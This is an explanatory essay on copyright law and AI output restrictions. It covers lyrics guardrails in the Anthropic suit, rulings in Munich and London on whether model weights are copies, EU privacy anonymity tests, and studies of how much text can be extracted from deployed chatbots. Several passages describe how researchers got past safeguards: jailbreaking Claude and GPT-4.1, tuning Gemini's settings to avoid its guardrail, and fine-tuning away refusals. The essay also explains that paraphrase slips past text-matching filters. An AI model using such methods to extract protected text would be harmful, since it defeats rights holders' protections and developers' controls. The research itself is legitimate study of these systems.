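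Getting lyrics for 499 songs out of 499 is far stronger evidence of copying than anything in *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. But the people who got them were deliberately asking for lyrics, so the result does not show how often ordinary users received them. The publishers partly answer this by saying that Anthropic's own records contain lyrics that Claude gave to users who wanted a translation, guitar chords or help with homework, and sometimes to users who had asked for something new. If Lee accepts that account, Anthropic will find it hard to argue that the outputs exist only because of the litigation.

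On fair use, the publishers distinguish *Bartz* and *Kadrey* by arguing that the authors in those cases had no infringing output to show. They also cite Anthropic's statement that it had no particular need for their lyrics, and argue that a company with no need for a work has no justification for copying it (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026).

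Guardrails make this argument harder for Anthropic to answer. Google could explain why its search index needed every page, but the more thoroughly Anthropic prevents Claude from supplying lyrics, the more it has to rely on their general value as examples of language to justify copying them. Anthropic offers this rationale, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria both accepted a version of it for books.

As in *Kadrey*, a text filter cannot prevent all of the alleged harm. The publishers say that Claude writes new lyrics that compete with theirs. They cite an estimate by the streaming service Deezer that by January 2026 people were uploading more than 60,000 AI-generated tracks to it every day.

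At a hearing on 21 October 2026, Judge Lee seemed receptive to Anthropic's defence that training on lyrics is fair use and suggested that even some "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery". Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes her frustration at not getting clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

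The categories matter because one guardrail can affect them very differently. A text-matching filter can block a close copy of known lyrics, but it is much less reliable when an answer rewrites half a chorus, and it is not designed to block a new song in a familiar style. It would therefore be difficult to give a single verdict on whether Claude's output infringes. No ruling on the motions had appeared by early December 2026.

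The same publishers brought a second suit in January 2026, over more than 20,000 songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed claims in that case on 4 November but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The dismissal did not resolve anything about the 499 songs.

### How a restriction can count against its owner

A company that filters its AI system's output must know something about the material it filters and be able to block it. Copyright owners can use that knowledge and that ability against the company.

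US law distinguishes direct infringers, who make the infringing copies, from companies that are liable for somebody else's infringement. Under the law as Lee applied it in 2025, a company was liable for *contributory* infringement if it knew of the infringement and either contributed materially to it or induced it. It was liable for *vicarious* infringement if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it.

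**Knowledge.** Lee dismissed both kinds of claim in March 2025. The publishers had shown neither that users were infringing nor that Anthropic knew about it, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit* (2025) reported. The publishers then rewrote their complaint around the guardrails. They alleged that Anthropic had:

- adopted guardrails because it had detected Claude reproducing lyrics;
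- collected prompts and answers containing lyrics in order to improve them;
- received a notice each time a request for lyrics triggered them;
- studied how users evaded them and when they failed.

In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), Judge Lee of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the allegations about Anthropic's guardrails, if true, made it plausible that the company had actual knowledge of specific infringements. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true", but the judge had to accept them at that stage, so the ruling established only that guardrails could prove knowledge.

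The allegations based on blocked requests are weaker than those based on guardrail failures. When a guardrail blocks a request for lyrics, the user gets no lyrics, so the infringement does not happen. Records of failures are much better evidence because they concern lyrics that users received. Developers need to study these failures to improve a filter, but future plaintiffs could use the results against them, which gives developers a reason not to study failures carefully.

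**Napster and imperfect filters.** Courts dealt with similar problems in early online music sharing. Napster let users copy songs from one another's computers and kept a central index of the available files. In February 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the record companies would probably win because Napster knew about infringing files and could have blocked them through its index.

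The following month Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to block songs that the companies listed. Napster first filtered file names, but users evaded the filter by misspelling them. It then switched to software that recognised the sound of a recording. Napster said the software caught more than 99% of the listed songs, but in July Patel ordered it to keep file transfers switched off until it did better. The Ninth Circuit upheld her order in 2002.

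No court has held an AI developer to a standard as strict as the one Judge Patel applied to Napster. Patel acted after an appeals court had found that Napster was probably breaking the law, whereas Anthropic accepted its obligations before any court had found it liable. Napster's users also went there mainly for music, while most people use Claude for other things. Still, the Napster orders are a precedent for ruling that a filter that works nearly all the time is inadequate.

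The Supreme Court's decision in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) discourages companies from going without a filter to avoid learning about infringement. Grokster and another company distributed file-sharing software without a central index, so they could not see what users copied. The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. Part of the evidence was that neither company had tried to develop filtering tools. However, if a product has substantial lawful uses, a failure to filter cannot prove this aim without other evidence.

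In March 2026 the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox* made it much harder to hold companies liable for copyright infringement they know their customers are committing. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music, and in 2019 a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company that provides a service is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended customers to use the service to infringe, and that knowing some customers do so is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the company induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

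After *Cox*, guardrail records cannot support a contributory claim if they prove only that the company knew of infringement. A filter may now even help the defendant, since it is hard to argue that a company intended the infringement it was trying to block. On 20 April 2026 the music publishers permanently dropped their contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic. The timing suggests that *Cox* influenced them, but Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) gives no reason. *Cox* did not change the test for vicarious infringement, which still depends on control and profit.

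Knowledge can also affect the damages for direct infringement. The maximum statutory damages are $30,000 per work, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 499 songs, wilfulness raises the maximum from about $15 million to about $75 million.

**Control.** The publishers now rely on direct infringement, which does not require proof of knowledge. They must show what the Ninth Circuit calls volitional conduct, which roughly means that Anthropic itself, not just the user, caused the copying. Anthropic says that the user who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. The publishers reply that Anthropic selected the training data and controls Claude's output, and they cite the guardrails as proof of that control.

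The argument about training data seems stronger than the one about guardrails. A copy shop that refuses to let customers photocopy banknotes has some control over its machines, but that does not make the shop responsible for making every copy its customers run off. Unlike a photocopier's user, Claude's user does not supply the original. Someone who asks for a new song and receives an old one has not chosen to copy anything, and the publishers argue that it would be unfair to call that person the infringer.

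The dispute about volition matters more now that the publishers have dropped their other claims. If Lee decides that users are the direct infringers, the publishers will no longer be able to hold Anthropic responsible for Claude's output in this suit, though they would still have their claim about the training copies.

Measures that keep something out of a model's output can also look like an attempt to hide copying. Federal law forbids removing copyright notices when a company has reason to know that this will conceal infringement. In an early ruling in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria allowed a claim under this law to proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta knew Llama was prone to reproducing copyright notices and took steps to make this less likely. The claim failed after he found that the training was fair use, which left no infringement to conceal. Judge Lee cited his early ruling when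 she allowed a similar claim against Anthropic.

### What no appeals court has decided

As of early December 2026, no US appeals court had ruled on whether training a generative model on copyrighted works is fair use. The Third Circuit ruled against Ross, but Ross's system was not generative. Appeals courts also had not said how much an output restriction strengthens a fair use defence, how often the restriction is allowed to fail, or whether text that a plaintiff extracts with a jailbreak counts as a failure. US courts had not settled whether the developer or the user makes the copy when a chatbot recites a protected text. Courts in Germany and England have begun to consider whether the model itself is a copy, in suits by the music rights society GEMA and the picture agency Getty Images.

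More trial court rulings should follow. In February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment trial gets pushed back in Concord Music v. Anthropic* listed fair use motions in cases against OpenAI, Nvidia, Stability AI, the music generator Suno and the developer of the Mosaic models, and noted that most of the schedules had already been delayed. In the New York litigation, OpenAI is defending itself partly with its count of verbatim outputs in chat logs. An appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which approved Google's fixed snippet limits and may therefore have to decide whether a low rate of observed copying should count as much in a defendant's favor.

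## If the model itself contains the text, does restricting its output help?

Copyright covers the making of copies, including copies that nobody sees. Someone who scans a novel without permission and locks the file in a drawer has still copied it. If a model's weights count as a copy of every novel they can reproduce, an output filter keeps people from reading the copy but leaves it in place. The developer then needs a defence for having the weights at all. Besides awarding damages, US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and the New York Times has asked for this remedy against OpenAI's models.

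In November 2025, the High Court in London held that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs it was trained on. Within a week, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics. US courts have not decided whether a model contains copies of works it was trained on, although Lemley and Cooper note that several have rejected the broader claim that a model is an infringing adaptation of everything in its training data.

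### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, a German society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT repeated large parts of them word for word when asked simple questions.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich court largely agreed. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains that the court treated the lyrics stored in the weights and the lyrics in the chatbot's answers as separate infringements. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) reports that the court considered storing the text in the model to be a reproduction even before anyone typed a prompt. On this reasoning, a perfect lyrics filter would have prevented the infringing answers but not the infringing storage.

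Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter could keep the lyrics out of the model's answers, but to comply with the ban on storage, OpenAI would presumably have to remove them from the weights, keep the models on servers outside Germany or obtain a licence.

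The court inferred from the models' output that their weights contained the lyrics. It also considered the probabilities the models gave to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the original wording, which were "often close to 100%", according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. GEMA's case about storage thus depended partly on answers that a filter might have blocked. If OpenAI had blocked them before GEMA collected its evidence, storing the lyrics would still have been infringement, but GEMA would have found it harder to prove.

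OpenAI relied on an exception in EU copyright law for text and data mining, the use of computers to find patterns in large collections of works. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied the exception to copying works to assemble training data, but not to training the model. Lyrics that remained in the finished model no longer served data mining. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, reports that the court also refused to hold users responsible for the infringing answers just because they had typed simple prompts.

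In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, the lawyer Jakub Wyczik argues that the court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the mining exception by treating incidental memorisation as infringement. His first point is not very persuasive for these lyrics, since a model that recites a song on request must hold enough information to reproduce it. His concern about the exception is more serious. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that all large generative models memorise some of their training data, so if memorising any protected material takes a model outside the exception, few could rely on it fully.

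The ruling is not final. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI over the training of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and the pictures it produced. Getty dropped both claims before judgment. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* links the withdrawal to Getty's acceptance that it had no evidence of training in the UK. That explains why Getty dropped the training claim better than why it dropped the claim about outputs. Stability had reportedly also blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, so an injunction would have had little left to stop.

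The blocking may therefore have helped to end the claim about outputs, but the judge never considered whether it was good enough. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, she had wording added to her order to make clear she had not ruled on the abandoned claims.

The remaining copyright claim concerned the model itself. UK law forbids importing or distributing an article that the defendant has reason to believe is an "infringing copy". According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal*, Getty relied on a section of the copyright statute about imported articles. It argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, whatever its weights contained, because making the model in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. Getty did not argue that the model contained its photographs.

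In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected the argument that the model's weights were an infringing copy of Getty's works on 4 November 2025. She held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and she found on the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored the works (Adde, 2026).

The London and Munich decisions conflict less than their results suggest. In the Munich case, the lyrics came out almost word for word, whereas the London claimant did not say its pictures were in the model. The London finding also does not cover every picture Stable Diffusion learned from. Researchers extracted the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from an early version, and Cooper and Grimmelmann regard this as definitive evidence that the model had memorised it.

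The judge gave Getty permission to appeal, calling the issue one "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" (Chambers, *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*). Getty still argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy (Tobitt 2025, Press Gazette). If Getty wins, neither an output filter nor proof that the model had memorised nothing would be a defence to a claim about an imported model.

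### How easily must the text come out?

In US law, a copy is a physical object in which a work is "fixed" stably enough for people to perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with a machine. A hard drive that stores a film is therefore a copy of the film. Language models are harder to classify because the same prompt may produce a passage from a novel on one attempt and something else on the next.

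Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is "straightforward to extract". They illustrate this with Llama 3.1 70B, one of Meta's open-weight models:

- **The first Harry Potter book.** Given a short piece of the opening, the model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, and it did so every time. They think a court would probably call this a copy.
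- ***Sandman Slim*.** This novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the suit against Meta, was in the training data. The model continued its opening with new text that named some of the characters but did not follow the book. On current evidence, they see no copy in the legal sense.
- **Works that come out only occasionally.** Someone might have to run a prompt hundreds or thousands of times to get the text. Here they tentatively conclude that there is probably no copy.

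Lemley and Cooper argue that a model that only occasionally produces a passage stores "a set of ingredients", not the finished work. Suppose a prompt produces a passage from a novel once in 1,000 attempts. It would be strange to say that the model had stored the other 999 answers, since it can generate more different texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. If it composes those answers as it generates them, perhaps it does the same with the passage.

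They also explain why this may be too generous to developers. One in 1,000 is far too often for chance. For books that a model had not seen in training, the probability of producing a given passage was at most about one in ten thousand trillion, so the memorised passage is at least ten trillion times as likely. It may also be the likeliest single continuation by a wide margin, in which case a program that searches for the most probable text will often find it with one prompt. Even without such a program, a user who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of seeing the passage at least once:

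1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Whether extraction is "straightforward" therefore depends on the method, and Lemley and Cooper accept that the legal answer could change as methods improve. A model that does not legally count as containing a copy of a novel when it is released might count as containing one later, because somebody has invented a better search method.

Lemley has represented defendants in several of the AI cases, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026. He and Cooper would prefer a rule based only on a model's outputs, which would suit developers. They read current law as making some models infringing unless a defence applies, and this reading is more credible because it goes against their preference.

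### The weights or the deployed system?

A commercial chatbot may refuse to recite a novel that its underlying model could easily recite. Whether extraction is "straightforward" then depends on whether a court tests the model alone or the system the public uses.

| Situation | If a court tests the weights | If a court tests the deployed system |
|---|---|---|
| The model readily recites a novel, but a filter reliably blocks it | Copy | No copy |
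| Someone publishes an easy way round the filter | Copy | Copy |
| The developer releases the weights to the public | Copy | Copy |
| The model produces the novel only after thousands of attempts | Probably no copy | Probably no copy |

Deciding whether a model is a copy by testing the deployed system would have strange results. Two companies could run identical weights, and only the one with the worse filter would possess a copy. A stranger who posted a jailbreak online could turn a lawful file into a copy without changing anything in it.

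The statute also fits the weights better, because its test is what people can get from the object in which the work is fixed. The developer's own engineers can run the model without the public filter. Lemley and Cooper mostly discuss extraction from the model itself and discuss the filter later, when they consider defences. But a closed model's weights would be difficult to test. Outsiders can reach the model only through its filters, so a copyright owner might need a court order to test it without them.

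Cooper and Grimmelmann say more firmly that a model which has memorised a work is a copy of it, whatever limits the developer places on prompts or answers. They also set a lower threshold than Lemley and Cooper, since the chance of producing the text only has to be high enough to rule out coincidence. In their example, a jukebox that swallows the coin half the time still contains the record. A passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts would probably pass this test. Cooper co-wrote both articles, and the later one distinguishes proving that a model has memorised a work from proving that it holds a legal copy.

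Economist Tyler Cowen mocked the idea that a model contains newspaper articles by saying one could find the same articles in a toothpick, given precise enough instructions for measuring it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that those instructions would have to contain the article. ChatGPT supplied paragraphs that were not in the New York Times's prompts, so they must have come from the model.

Their comparison with Google Books shows that restricting output can still help even if the model is a copy. Google's scans were copies, but withholding some pages and snippets from display supported its fair use defence. In their analogy, those pages and snippets are like text that a model has memorised but never regurgitates.

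An AI developer could use a filter in the same way. Lemley and Cooper think that a copy in the weights might be fair use for the same reasons as training, especially if the model never outputs the text. They add that the model, unlike the training dataset, is usually a commercial product or the basis of one, which could hurt developers.

Lemley and Cooper also suggest that a court might excuse a well-guarded copy as *de minimis* (too trivial to count). Courts have excused film-makers when a copyrighted picture appeared so briefly in the background that viewers would hardly notice it. A novel behind a strong filter is arguably even less noticeable. But no court has applied the doctrine to a model, and Lemley and Cooper cite a study that found the *de minimis* argument usually fails, so fair use looks like the better defence.

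Developers would lose another defence if the model is a copy. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for customers who used its video recorders to infringe copyright, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. AI companies have compared their models to video recorders, but Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a recorder does not come with films inside it. The Sony rule protects companies only from liability for what their customers do. A developer whose model contains a novel has made that copy itself, so it could be a direct infringer regardless of what users type.

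German law has no general fair use defence. If the Munich ruling survives the appeal, a German developer would be less able than an American one to defend what the model's weights contain by pointing to a good output filter.

### Like Company v. Google

The Hungarian news publisher Like Company sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot, and the case reached the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. *Beyond AI News Summaries* (Fernández Carballo, 2026) describes it as the Court's first case on generative AI.

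In an EU case, an Advocate General, an independent adviser who gives an opinion before the judges decide, suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* takes this as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles.

Output restrictions help much more against liability for infringing responses than against the storage claim in *GEMA*, because if Gemini never reproduces an article, its responses cannot infringe the rights in it. The opinion does not bind the Court, but the Court's judgment will bind national courts, including those in Munich, on the points of EU law it decides.

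### Personal data in the weights

Privacy law raises a similar problem when a model has memorised somebody's address or medical history. EU data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so developers would benefit if their models counted as anonymous. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, set out its test for anonymity in *Opinion 28/2024*.

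The Board did not accept that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. To qualify, the model has to meet two conditions, both concerning people whose data went into its training:

1. the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model is insignificant;
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

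Regulators have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. In doing so, they must weigh the cost and time an attempt would take and the technology available.

The Board thus requires a model to pass both tests, whereas copyright lawyers might have to choose between them. An output filter helps with the second test but does little for the first, because someone with direct access to the weights can bypass it. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger protection in the weights themselves than one that only a company's employees can use.

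Developers can support a claim of anonymity with the results of attack tests. Testers may try to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, reconstruct records, or make the model regurgitate them. Regulators can consider how thorough the tests were and whether they covered current methods, since the failure of a weak attack is poor evidence that a better one would fail. They also look at the developer's documentation, so a company that kept no record of its tests will struggle to show that its model is anonymous.

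This standard is stricter than the one Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright. Under their approach, a novel that a model outputs once in 1,000 attempts may not count as a copy. If a model revealed a patient's diagnosis that often, the risk would be hard to call insignificant, particularly in a chatbot with millions of users.

A model that fails the test can still be lawful, but data protection law applies to it, and the developer needs a legal basis for using the data. Many developers rely on their "legitimate interests", which regulators weigh against the interests of the people concerned. The Board lists output filters among the measures that can reduce harm to those people, so a filter that cannot make a model anonymous may still help make its use lawful.

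## How much protected text can still be got out of deployed systems?

In the late summer of 2025, researchers recovered nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from one commercial AI system and most of it from two others. A year later, OpenAI told a New York court that its expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for articles by the news publishers suing it and had found 24 copied passages. These results can both be right, although the first suggests that restrictions on copyrighted output are weak and the second that they hardly ever fail. The first measures how much text researchers could extract when they tried, and the second measures how often copied passages appeared in the conversations searched.

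### How a text-matching filter works

A text-matching filter compares a model's answer with an index of protected text. To build the index, a program cuts each protected text into short overlapping runs of words or tokens. While the model writes, the filter looks up each new run of the same length in the index. If it finds a match, or several in a row, it stops the answer or withholds it.

Suppose a novel opens with "The lighthouse keeper counted nine gulls before breakfast and trusted none of them", and the filter uses runs of six words. The sentence has 13 words, so the index holds eight runs from it. The first is "the lighthouse keeper counted nine gulls". If a user asks for the opening, the filter stops the answer when the model reaches "gulls", because its last six words match that run. If the model wrote "ten gulls" by mistake, the first five runs would not match, but the sixth, "gulls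 before breakfast and trusted none", still would. A thorough paraphrase shares no run with the original, so the filter lets it through.

If a filter reacts to short runs of matching text, it blocks ordinary phrases that also occur in some book, but if it requires longer runs, it lets more copied text through before it reacts.

OpenAI (2026) describes its filter in a brief against book authors, including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, who are suing it in the same New York litigation. The company considers it infeasible to check every answer against all its training text, which totals hundreds of billions or trillions of words. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which runs of words are in the index without storing the words themselves. Several formulas turn each run into positions in a long row of zeros, and the program changes those zeros to ones. To check a new run,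 the program finds its positions in the same way. If any of them still holds a zero, the run is definitely not in the index. If they all hold ones, it probably is, though other runs may have filled the same positions by chance.

A Bloom filter never misses a run of text in its index, but OpenAI indexed only the training passages that internal tests found its models were most prone to repeat. If the tests missed a passage, this filter will not stop the model from reciting it.

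OpenAI calls the filter a "fail-safe" behind three other measures. The company removes duplicate passages from the training data, adjusts training to discourage memorisation, and trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The first two change what the model memorises and are not output restrictions, so the filter alone cannot explain a low rate of copying in ChatGPT's answers.

### Four commercial systems and thirteen books

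Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract thirteen books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 through the companies' APIs. Eleven of the books were still in copyright in the United States. An open-weight model was already known to have memorised most of the thirteen heavily, so the selection favoured books that were more likely to be extractable.

In the first stage of the test, the researchers gave a system the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue word for word. They went on to the second stage only if a single exact run covered at least 60% of the short passage they were looking for. They then asked the system to keep going, without giving it any more of the book, until it refused, wrote something like "THE END" or reached the request limit. This often took hundreds of requests. Only Claude and GPT-4.1 needed a jailbreak.

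As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it. All four failed at the first stage. This is good evidence that the long matches for older books came from memorisation rather than skilful guessing.

The researchers measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, almost exact runs. They calculated it as follows:

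1. Find the runs of words that are identical in the book and the output and come in the same order in both.
2. Join neighbouring runs separated by no more than two words, and discard anything shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words that remain and divide by the number of words in the book.

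For example, suppose a system reproduces 90 words of a 3,000-word story, gets one word wrong, reproduces the next 60 and then diverges from the text. Later it reproduces another 80 words. The measure joins the first two runs into a block of 150 matching words, which is long enough to count, but excludes the 80-word run as too short. Near-verbatim recall is 150 ÷ 3,000, or 5%. The measure is deliberately strict because short matches can be coincidences.

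The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| System | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 480 | $119.97 | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 171 | $2.44 | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 52 | $8.16 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
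| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini had a guardrail against reciting copyrighted material. It interrupted some early runs, but the researchers found settings that mostly avoided it.

Claude also produced at least 94% of *Frankenstein*, *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*, the only one of the three still in copyright in the United States. But most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, and the first stage failed on all four systems for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*. Even a small percentage of a long book can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok came to about 3,700 words.

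The researchers used different settings for each system, generally reported their best run, and cautioned against using the figures to compare the companies. A different method might also extract more text than these figures show. Newer models have since superseded all four. Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application by late November 2025, but the method still worked on some of the systems on 9 December, three months after the researchers had warned the companies.

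No comparable test of a model released in 2026 appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether current systems reproduce protected text as readily as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, or whether their developers have solved the problem.

### What a model holds when nothing filters it

Open-weight models show most clearly what training leaves in the weights. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) extracted the whole first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B. Ahmed and colleagues explain that this extraction gave the same result every time because the researchers could control how the model chose its words, which customers of a commercial system cannot do.

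GPT-4.1's restrictions did not necessarily hold back the other 96% of the book, because GPT-4.1 is a different model and may have memorised less. There is some evidence that its refusals mattered. Every successful run on GPT-4.1 ended in a refusal, which for Harry Potter came at the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they used a more intensive procedure that supplied more of the book's own text. Measuring how much a restriction contributes would require testing the same model with and without it.

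Commercial systems have leaked training text for years. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted passages from an early version of ChatGPT. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words.

Newer research uses fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, which OpenAI and Google sell as a service. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes experiments on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, all of which refused to produce long excerpts when asked directly. After fine-tuning on one author's books, the models wrote out passages from other books when given plot summaries of those passages. The paper reports that this recovered as much as 85–90% of a book.

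That headline figure is probably much too high. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, points out that the paper that reported it counts any match of five or more consecutive words. The usual minimum for claiming that a match comes from memorization is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The experimenters also generated 100 answers for each passage, or about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so a phrase like "two cups on the table" had many chances to match. The summaries in the prompts kept the order of events and sometimes the author's wording, so they may have supplied part of the answer. The paper reports no control test on books that were absent from the models' training data.

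Cooper has a stake in how the field measures memorisation, having worked on both the Llama study and the test of four commercial systems, but readers can check the five-word threshold in the paper's definition. Cooper accepts that some of the longest matches, at hundreds of consecutive words, are genuine. Earlier experiments had also used fine-tuning to recover pieces of New York Times articles from ChatGPT. A developer that sells fine-tuning therefore cannot rely on refusal training alone, because customers may be able to remove the refusals with further training.

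### Copying in ordinary conversations

Chat logs record what happens when people use a system for their own purposes. The figure of 24 copied passages comes from OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September in the publishers' case. According to PayAuthors, OpenAI repeated the figure in its October brief.

The sample contained 24 copied passages in 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. Another sample of the same size might, by chance, have contained 18 or 31. The usual 95% range for a count of 24 is about 15 to 36, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million if the sample was random.

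OpenAI says that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, and its brief in the authors' case gives figures for books.

| Who counted | Works searched for | Copied passages per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | All the news plaintiffs' articles | 1.2 |
| Experts for the New York Times and Daily News papers | Their articles | 1.1 |
| Expert for Ziff Davis | Its articles | 0.2 |
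| Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | Its articles | 0.08 |
| Expert for The Intercept | Its articles | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's expert | The authors' 212 books | 0.7 |
| The authors' side | The same books | 0.3 |

The passages were short. The longest exact matches that OpenAI reports from the news articles had 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 matches with books, 12 had at most 32 words, and the other two had 67 and 122. Many of the passages are shorter than the 37 words that researchers normally require as proof of memorisation, so some may be well-known quotations or coincidences.

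Each rate covers only the plaintiffs' works. The publishers have identified more than 10.8 million articles, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, but these are a small part of the protected text a model trains on. A search of the same conversations for every copyrighted book, article and song would find more copying, but nobody has reported how much.

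OpenAI's expert also sent the models prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles. None of the more than 68,000 answers contained a copied passage. This doesn't rule out a copying rate well above the one in the logs. If each answer had a 40 in a million chance of containing a copied passage, more than thirty times the rate in the logs, there would still be about a one in fifteen chance of finding none in 68,000 answers.

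### The publishers' objections

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from using the 20 million conversations as evidence. News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that the sample is unrepresentative for several reasons:

- **Deleted chats.** OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the New York Times sued, and went on deleting them after the court ordered it in May 2025 to stop.
- **Substitutions.** By the publishers' count, OpenAI replaced about 10% of the conversations selected for the sample, some because it had deleted them and others because of what it called a processing error.
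- **Redactions.** OpenAI first handed over the sample with 19 billion redactions, which the magistrate judge said made it "unusable". A later version had fewer, but they still covered some of the publishers' names and web addresses, which made it harder to search for their work.
- **Web searches.** The sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up a news article online before answering.

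The substitutions alone are unlikely to change the conclusion. If copying were ten times as common in the missing tenth as in the rest, the full sample would have contained about 46 copied passages instead of 24, a rate of 2.3 per million. The effect of the deletions is harder to assess because nobody can examine the deleted chats. People may be especially likely to delete chats in which they asked for something they knew they should not have.

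The objection about web searches is more serious. When ChatGPT reads an article online, the text is in its input, so it can copy the article without having memorised it. A low rate of copying from memory therefore does not show how often ChatGPT copies from pages it reads. OpenAI says ChatGPT extracts facts from such pages and limits how many words an answer can take from any one source.

The result also depends on what is counted. A count of verbatim passages leaves out summaries, and the publishers complain that ChatGPT "closely summariz[es]" their articles. OpenAI answers that nobody owns the facts in a news story. In July 2025, before the publishers had the sample, their expert expected 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations to contain relevant output, according to a letter to the court from OpenAI (2025). That is 10 to 60 per million, roughly 8 to 50 times OpenAI's later count, but "relevant"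 may have included more than exact copies.

The publishers' motion was still pending in early September. They have not yet asked for judgment on ChatGPT's outputs, because they say that claim must wait for a decision on the missing evidence. The wider fair use dispute was also undecided on 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Judge Sidney Stein had just accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

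### Why both findings can be true

The rate of copying in ordinary use depends on how often people ask for protected text and how often the system supplies it when asked. If one conversation in 100,000 includes a request for one of the publishers' articles, and ChatGPT complies with 12% of those requests, the logs will contain 1.2 copied passages per million conversations. The rate would be the same if only one conversation in 833,000 included such a request and ChatGPT always complied. The restrictions usually work in the first case but never in the second. A court would need to know what share of the requests succeeded to tell these cases apart, and OpenAI's headline figure does not include this.

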